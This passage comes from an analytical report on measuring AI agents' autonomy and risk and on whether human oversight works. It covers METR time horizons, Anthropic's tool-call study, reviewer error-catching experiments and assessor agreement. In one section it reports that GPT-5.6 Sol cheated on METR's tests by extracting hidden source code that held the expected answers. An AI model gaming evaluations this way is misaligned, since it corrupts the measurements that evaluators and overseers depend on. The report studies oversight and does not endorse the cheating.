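METR also publishes 80% horizons, but a company that pays invoices needs a much higher success rate. If the curve in the example still applied at 99%, the model would reach that success rate only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

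The hours in an agent's "time horizon" measure the difficulty of tasks, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for four hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A time horizon is therefore a measure of capability, and would not by itself establish a model's "level of autonomy" under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act.

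The measure also does not suit every system. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the screener's 2,000 applications a month would count as one short task repeated 2,000 times.

### The latest time horizons

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Nearly 5 hours |
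| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 11 hours, if cheating counts as failure |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Horizons grow roughly threefold in a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one.

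Test results therefore go out of date quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, recalls that in January she expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra passed that figure weeks before the year ended.

A provider can replace an agent's model overnight, which weakens the argument that capability is steadier than permissions. Reading a new payment limit takes a minute, but METR needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a model's time horizon and doesn't test every release.

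### How far to trust the figures

The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the suite had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable on that suite, so the November update added longer tasks.

The human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) released the earlier suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In a blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, though, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

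Task difficulty for AI also does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

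Cheating can matter more than any of this. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

- about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures
- about 71 hours if METR discards them
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes

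METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for measuring honest work. But the ability to find hidden files is especially relevant to an assessor who wants to know what the office agent could reach, and the lower score excludes that skill.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Much office work is vaguer. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

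Other researchers have tried agents on their own organizations' work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents data on how its researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

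A 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours on that work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from such data that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that the 80% horizon from benchmarks is 33 times the one inside OpenAI. But METR hadn't measured the benchmark figure, so he extrapolated it from an index of other test scores, and the true ratio could be quite different. The direction of the gap is more believable than its size, because METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

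A long time horizon would be a reason to expect that the office agent could carry out a complicated plan, including a harmful one. It would be poor evidence that the agent reads invoices correctly. The company's own test on 600 old invoices is a much better way to check that.

### Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls

Anthropic used two sources for its February 2026 study. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. The second was Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions.

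Anthropic had Claude score the tool calls in the API sample from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could do substantial harm. The score is therefore closer to what NIST calls consequence than to what it calls risk. An agent that appears to follow explicit instructions gets a low autonomy score, and one that appears to operate independently gets a high one. The office agent might score low on autonomy for paying an invoice that the manager had told it to pay, even if nobody approved the payment itself.

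Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. The table gives some of its examples at the extremes.

| Group of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes in live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
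| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Monitoring a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most calls were low-risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest were security tests rather than real attacks. Retrieving medical records scored twice as high for risk as trading cryptocurrency but less than half as high for autonomy, which supports rating risk and autonomy separately.

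The study's main figures are shares of all the tool calls in the sample:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures are fairly reassuring, but about 200,000 calls still came from agents with no visible safeguard, and 270,000 had no visible human involvement. People were also less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

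### How well Anthropic checked the scores

Claude produced all these classifications, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying customer data. The researchers checked Claude's answers against internal data where they could. When Claude classified a transcript as having no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled transcripts as having human involvement when there was none. This can happen when a transcript contains a person's message only because the agent is moderating it.

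Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. That is right for what the transcripts contain, but a customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see, so the true share could be above or below 73%.

The risk and autonomy scores are harder to check. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level and considers the scores useful mainly for comparing actions. In separate research on Claude Code, Anthropic compared a model's labels with automatic records and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. Automatic records can confirm what an agent did, but not what harm the action might have caused.

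### What sampling by tool call distorts

The study's percentages are shares of tool calls, not of agents or companies, so agents that make many calls dominate the results. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

Suppose ten companies each use one agent. One is a coding agent that makes 9,100 calls a month, all with a person involved. The other nine are finance agents that each make 100 calls a month with nobody involved. About 91% of the calls in a random sample would involve a person, although nine of the ten agents work without one.

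The share of irreversible calls can similarly understate how many tasks involve an irreversible action. If an agent opened 99 files and then emailed a supplier in every task, only 1% of its calls would be irreversible, but every task would end with an irreversible action. At the 0.8% that Anthropic found, an agent that made 125 calls per task would take one irreversible action per task on average.

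The published results can also omit rare uses, because Anthropic excludes groups with too few calls or customers to protect privacy. If only two companies let agents control industrial equipment, that group might not appear in the results, however dangerous the use was.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works on each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

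Running time is an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model would seem less autonomous because it would finish the same work sooner, and harder tasks would lengthen turns even if the user changed no approval settings.

Approvals and interruptions are more direct evidence. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

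That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who give up after ten. They may also set harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. An assessor who counted every stop as an approval step would greatly overestimate how often people authorised an action.

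The approval figures are probably outdated. In February, the default was to approve each action by hand, but it switched to auto mode in August. New users may now have automatic approval without choosing it, so a high rate of automatic approval no longer shows that users' trust has grown with experience.

### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It cites the smooth growth in the length of the longest turns, which should have jumped with each new model if capability alone had caused the growth. It also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

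Anthropic also contrasts METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, which is about 42 minutes. The two numbers are not comparable, because METR's horizon measures how long a task would take a person, while turn length measures how long the agent ran. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, it does three and a half hours of human work in 42 minutes, not far below the horizon. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas a turn in Claude Code ends whenever the agent asks a question.

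Anthropic acknowledges most of this and says in a footnote that it does not try to reason across the two metrics. But its main text still concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than they can handle. Even if the metrics were in the same units, a 50% horizon would be a strange standard for how much latitude a model can handle, because a manager who refuses to delegate work that an agent gets wrong half the time isn't wasting its abilities.

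The data from Anthropic's staff are better evidence that autonomy can grow alongside good results, but they don't show how much further autonomy could grow. The finance manager's company could test this by removing the approval step for a random half of its invoices under €100 and comparing the error rates. If the rates were the same, the approvals had been preventing few errors.

### Surveys and the AI Agent Index

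Surveys can cover agents that run on any company's model, as well as human review that the model's provider never sees. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by people. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that people were usually involved. But the survey relies on what people report about their own systems, and agents have changed a great deal since 2025.

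The 2025 AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues relies on what developers publish or tell its researchers, so it covers what its 30 products allow but not how often people use each setting. For example, it could record that a coding agent offers automatic approval, but not that experienced users turn it on twice as often as beginners.

More recent data suggest that agents are spreading beyond programming. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the average lawyer or recruiter at the company now produces more than 85% of their AI output with Codex, its coding agent, instead of ChatGPT. OpenAI is not a typical employer, and the volume of output doesn't show how many actions people approved. Still, supervising an agent may be harder in fields like law and recruiting than in software, where people can run the code to see whether it works.

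### What providers cannot see

A provider sees only its own traffic, and often only part of that. Anthropic can't observe agents that run on other companies' models, and on its API it can't reliably link separate requests into one session. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades in its sample really happened. Anthropic sells the agents it is measuring, so it has an interest in reassuring results.

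These are good reasons not to treat 73% as the share of all agents' actions that involve a person. They matter less for comparisons within one product, such as between new and experienced users of Claude Code, where Anthropic can see the whole session.

Outside testers also depend on providers. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR reports that it didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

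In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic calls on other developers to publish evidence of how people use their agents. If developers used common definitions, researchers could at least check whether Anthropic's findings hold for other companies' agents. The post describes an agent as a combination of a model, its instructions and guardrails, its tools and the environment where it runs. The customer usually controls the environment, so even complete data from every provider would leave gaps.

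The organization that uses an agent can fill many of them from its own logs. Suppose the office agent makes 12,000 tool calls in a month, including 400 payments and 300 emails to suppliers. These are less than 6% of its calls, but the agent makes unapproved payments on all 30 nights. The company also knows that the finance manager reads a summary each morning, but the model's provider might not be able to see this.

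Such logs describe the agent only as it was when the company recorded them. If the company raises the payment limit to €50,000, the old test results still apply to the same kinds of invoice, but no log yet shows how the agent or the manager behaves when payments are ten times as large.

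## Whether human oversight lowers the risk

If the finance manager started approving every payment, *Recursive Governance* would put the office agent in a lower tier, and most autonomy scales would give it a lower level. The OCC also suggests that banks take human oversight into account, but the manager's approval would not change the agent's class under the EU AI Act. The dispute is over whether the presence of a reviewer is a good enough reason to expect less harm.

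A person *in the loop* approves each action before it happens. A person *on the loop*, as in the OCC's framework, watches the system work and can intervene, for example by monitoring a live list of payments with a stop button.

### How a reviewer changes the expected loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from an automated decision into three factors:

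E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure becomes harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the expected severity of that harm. A reviewer mainly affects P(H | F, A). If every failed output does harm once someone carries it out, P(H | F, A) is the share of failures that get through review, which a company can measure.

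Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments, averaging €1,500 each, and gets 2% of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors let through | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | €300,000 |
| Catches 40% | 80 | 120 | €180,000 |
| Catches 90% | 180 | 20 | €30,000 |

A company could truthfully say that either reviewed agent has a human in the loop, although one loses six times as much money as the other. The company with the weaker reviewer could also reduce its loss to €90,000 by halving the agent's error rate to 1%.

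Srivastava and Sah give a similar example of a lender whose AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each harmful failure costs $50,000. Reviewers who catch 85% of failures reduce the monthly loss from $1,500,000 to $225,000, at a cost of $100,000. But the 85% is an assumption. Reviewers who caught only 40% would still save more than they cost, but they would let through 18 harmful decisions a month instead of 4 or 5.

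Nobody has yet tested this framework against data on real incidents, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. It treats the failure rate as independent of the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that companies may test highly automated systems more rigorously, in which case a company that adds a reviewer might test less and so raise the failure rate. Severity can also depend on which errors the reviewer misses. A reviewer who misses 20 wrong payments of €5,000 costs the company €100,000, while one who misses 120 wrong payments of €100 costs it only €12,000.

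The formula also leaves out the harm of rejecting good actions. A reviewer who blocked all 10,000 payments would let no errors through, but no supplier would get paid. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, avoids this problem by counting the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those it removes.

The formula can be used to check whether a scoring scheme lowers its risk score by the right amount for human review. *Recursive Governance* lowers an agent's autonomy score from 5 to 1 when a human approves every action, which reduces the product of impact and autonomy by 80%. If that product measured expected harm, the reduction would be accurate only for reviewers who catch about 80% of failures.

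### How many errors reviewers catch

Reviewers in recent experiments mostly caught fewer than that. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those it required. They spent about 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or 8 seconds each.

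The 59.6% block rate may slightly understate how well participants did. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed and some may have welcomed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the actions. The money and messages also weren't real, so participants had little reason to be careful.

Another 44 people in the experiment saw only ten requests, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so fewer interruptions didn't appear to make people stricter. However, even the full set of 18 requests is probably too few to tire anyone. Another 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about.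 People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Errors that look like good work are harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each worked on six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

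Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead experts in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

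General training in AI doesn't seem to stop people from being misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice had none. Since all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

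Some studies found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the predicted chance of following wrong AI advice in an identification task was 8.3% for US military cadets at West Point and 18.2% for members of the public. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so 7% is not the rate at which pathologists failed to catch the AI's errors. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

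These results vary too much for a company to apply a published detection rate to its own reviewers. Even within the programming experiment, the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Most of the experiments also contained far more errors than a reviewer would normally see. In Yan's study, 39% of the actions were overreaching, whereas the office agent got 0.5% of its test invoices wrong. Someone who sees 199 good payments for every bad one may well stop looking closely. Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

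*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who must approve individual actions start rubber-stamping them as the number grows. It recommends reserving individual approval for decisions that are high-value or affect vulnerable people, and monitoring the rest. For instance, the finance manager could be asked to approve only payments above €3,000. High rates of automatic approval in Claude Code suggest that many users of coding agents have already stopped approving each step.

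### Recruiters who review an AI's choices

Bias is a harder problem for a reviewer than a wrong payment, because the reviewer may share it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

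The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Without AI they favoured women, but with the generic AI they favoured men. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overrode the AI partly to choose the kinds of people they already preferred, so letting a recruiter overrule the screener would not necessarily make the results fairer.

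Data from real recruitment are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's recommendations. The fairest lists came from recruiters who assessed the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

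The recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, so the two kinds of search may have differed in other ways. Kaya also works for Jobindex. Still, the study suggests that review works better when the reviewer does some of the work independently. Jobindex recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per job and could add anyone they found, whereas a recruiter who opens only the top of the screener's ranking does no independent search.

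### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. People are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them, yet the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and lets vendors and government agencies avoid accountability for the harm it does. For example, if the screener wrongly rejects someone, its provider can point out that a recruiter made the final decision.

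The strength of this argument depends on what would happen without the oversight. Suppose clerks used to make the 10,000 payments themselves and got 50 wrong. The agent gets 200 wrong, so the company uses it only because a clerk will approve each payment. If the clerk catches 40% of the agent's errors, 120 get through, more than twice as many as before. Review has then raised the company's risk even though it lowered the agent's, because the company wouldn't have used the agent without it. If the clerk catches 90%, only 20 errors get through and the company is better off.

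Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. This would suit a city council that wanted to use the screener, but it is less clear who would give such approval for a private employer.

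Defenders of human oversight accept part of the criticism. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the concern that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems, and asks when it is effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several conditions. Reviewers should know that they may override the system, and doing so should not harm their careers. They should also train on cases known to be wrong, and see the system's confidence and limits when they decide. A clerk with a target of 60 approvals an hour might approve a doubtful payment just to keep up.

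The design of the approval screen matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's annotations were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A company could therefore make rejecting a payment as quick as approving it, and ask for an explanation afterwards.

Another defence of human oversight is that the experiments are unrealistic. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence or none. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also objects that most experiments use artificial checking tasks. These are fair reasons to doubt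 the exact percentages, but the radiologists were experts doing a familiar kind of task, and wrong suggestions still affected them badly.

Green and these defenders agree that an organization should have evidence that its oversight works. This supports the European Commission's rule of ignoring oversight in classifying products before sale, when the provider can't know who will review the system's output or how well. A company that ranks its own agents can test its reviewers, so it has less reason to ignore oversight. It could rate each agent as if nobody reviewed its work, and lower the rating only after measuring how many errors the reviewers catch.

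### Measuring oversight instead of labelling it

According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), tests of compliance with the EU AI Act will probably range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist takes little effort, but it would give the same result for a reviewer who catches 40% of errors as for one who catches 90%. Experiments could measure the difference, but many companies lack the expertise to run them, though they can still collect some simpler measures.

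The most direct measure is the *seeded-error detection rate*. The company plants wrong invoices among the real ones, counts how many the reviewer stops, and cancels any that the reviewer misses before they are paid. If the reviewer stops 40 of 50, the rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%.

The rate at which reviewers catch planted errors will overstate how often they catch real ones if the planted errors are easier to spot. For example, a duplicate invoice is more obvious than a forged one with a single altered digit in the account number. Reviewers may also check more carefully when they know about the test, or when the planted errors make mistakes seem common.

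The company should also count how many good payments the reviewer rejects, because a single accuracy figure would not show a change in how much evidence the reviewer requires before deciding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations can cause such a change even when people's overall performance stays the same.

Seeded errors are less useful for the screener, because people may disagree about which rankings are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that providers, deployers, lawmakers and courts may interpret fairness in hiring differently. An employer could plant pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and check whether the recruiter treats them alike. This would test whether the recruiter is consistent, but not whether the best applicants get interviews.

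*Time per approval* is easier to collect, because most approval systems already record it. A very short time is good evidence of a poor review, since nobody can check a ten-page invoice in three seconds. But a long time is weak evidence of a good review, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defects. Counting clicks and keystrokes wouldn't help much, since the programmers who fixed a defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading the code.

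The *override rate* is the share of the system's actions or recommendations that people reject or change. A rate of zero over thousands of decisions is suspicious, but it could also mean the system is very good. Other rates are just as ambiguous. A perfect reviewer of the 10,000 payments would reject the 200 with errors, an override rate of 2%. A reviewer who rejected 200 at random would have the same rate but catch only about four of the errors. If managers set a target for overrides, reviewers could easily meet it by rejecting at random. The override rate is more informative if someone checks a sample of both the rejected and the approved actions.

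The most relevant measure for a person on the loop is the *time to stop a running agent*. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff halted it. If the losses built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million.

Testing only the stop button would underestimate how long a person takes to stop a system, because somebody has to notice the problem first. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes the 2018 crash in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg. A human operator was supposed to be watching, but the car gave an alert only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Srivastava and Sah therefore rate the speed of detection separately from the ability to override, and a bad rating on either gives the system a high automation level.

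If the office agent starts making wrong payments at two in the morning and the finance manager first reads the summary at eight, stopping it takes six hours, even if the agent halts within two seconds of an order to stop. The company could measure this delay with an unannounced drill, in which a test copy of the agent starts paying dummy invoices twice and somebody records how long the manager takes to notice and shut it down.

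## Whether assessors agree and whether scores predict incidents

A company can check its risk classifications by seeing whether two assessors give the same agent the same rating, and whether agents with higher ratings go on to have more incidents. It can't compare a rating with a known answer, as it can when it tests a reviewer with planted invoice errors, because nobody knows an agent's true risk in advance. Researchers have done some work on agreement but very little on whether ratings predict incidents.

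### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two assessors separately sort the same 100 systems.

| | Second assessor: high-risk | Second assessor: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: high-risk** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **First assessor: not high-risk** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 70 systems. But even if both had handed out their labels at random, they would have agreed on about 54: 12 that both called high-risk (40% × 30%) and 42 that neither did (60% × 70%). Cohen's kappa measures how far they improved on chance:

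κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Researchers commonly call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate" and up to 0.80 "substantial", but these cut-offs are arbitrary. In the example, the assessors agreed on only 20 of the 50 systems that at least one of them called high-risk. With 100 systems, the kappa estimate is also imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.54.

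Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a label is rare. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled 300 records of how organizations responded to AI incidents. For one label, on protections against conflicts of interest, they agreed on 97% of the records, but kappa was only 0.17. Both applied the label to one record and only one of them applied it to nine others, so nearly all their agreement was on records where neither used it. If a company had three high-risk agents among 300, its assessors could agree on a similarly high percentage of agents while rarely identifying the same ones as high-risk.

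For ordered levels, kappa also depends on how heavily small disagreements are penalised. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on two. Kappa was 0.53 if any difference counted as full disagreement, and 0.63 or 0.74 under two methods that penalise small differences less. Changing one rating would have raised the highest figure to 0.87. A vendor that reports "substantial agreement" on autonomy levels should therefore report the weighting method and the number of systems rated.

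### How consistently people judge autonomy

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports the largest test of classification frameworks, a CSET experiment in which 361 people in the United States made 1,831 classifications with four frameworks. The participants came from an online marketplace for small tasks, and each classified three to five systems from short descriptions.

CSET counted a rating as consistent if at least 65% of participants chose the same level, and as accurate if that level matched the experts' choice. Participants rated autonomy both consistently and accurately for at most a quarter of the systems. With the best of the three shorter frameworks, they rated five of eight systems consistently for impact but only two of eight for autonomy.

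That framework replaced levels such as "high" and "low" with descriptions of what the system does without a person. The system can flag information, make a decision or recommendation for someone to act on, or carry out the action itself. On this scale, the screener would be in the middle and the office agent at the top. A summary table of the levels also improved people's ratings, so some of the disagreement came from the wording of the scales.

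People can also agree on the wrong answer. Using the longest framework, 76% of participants rated a program that predicts drug interactions as having medium autonomy, while the experts had rated it low. Aiken treats accuracy, meaning how often participants matched the experts' answers, as the weaker measure because the experts sometimes disagreed among themselves.

Results look better under a lower threshold. Notes published by the OECD (2022), which helped develop the longest framework, list autonomy among the dimensions that people classified relatively well, because a majority classified it correctly for all but two systems. A majority can be as little as 51%, which would fail CSET's test.

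The three researchers who scored agents from their code for Cihon and colleagues often disagreed about what the agents could do, although professional assessors who can see an agent's settings should do better than members of the public with a short description. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated work tasks. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which is interpreted much like kappa), was 0.54 on how far AI could automate a task and 0.51 on how much human involvement was feasible. The study had included extra reviews where experts' ratings were far apart.

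Liu, Saxena and Asthana acknowledge that subjective scoring is a main limitation of the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, but they report no test of whether assessors agree. Because a single high rating makes an agent high-risk under ARC, assessors could agree on nearly every rating and still often disagree on the tier. Suppose an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a high rating (3) on each of the twelve dimensions, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong 3 is then 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

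### Agreement on the EU AI Act's classes

*Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (appliedAI, 2023) applied drafts of the EU AI Act to AI systems used in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not clearly class the other 40%, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. It grouped the unclear cases under critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) gives the sample size as 106 systems, which means about 42 were unclear.

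The study predates the exemptions in Article 6(3), so its figures don't reflect them. appliedAI classed some systems as unclear only because it lacked details about them, which better drafting of the law would not have fixed.

A larger successor, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), applied the final Act to 628 German startups. It classed 142 as high-risk, which is 25.4% of the 559 it could classify. The other 69 (11%) were unclear, so the high-risk share of all 628 could be anywhere from 23% to 34%. This range is much narrower than in 2023, but the samples differ too much to show that the final law is clearer than the drafts.

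In 2021 the European Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The new figure doesn't directly contradict this, because the study counted only each startup's riskiest product, and the startups had 2,451 AI use cases in total. The study also did not account for the Article 6(3) exemptions.

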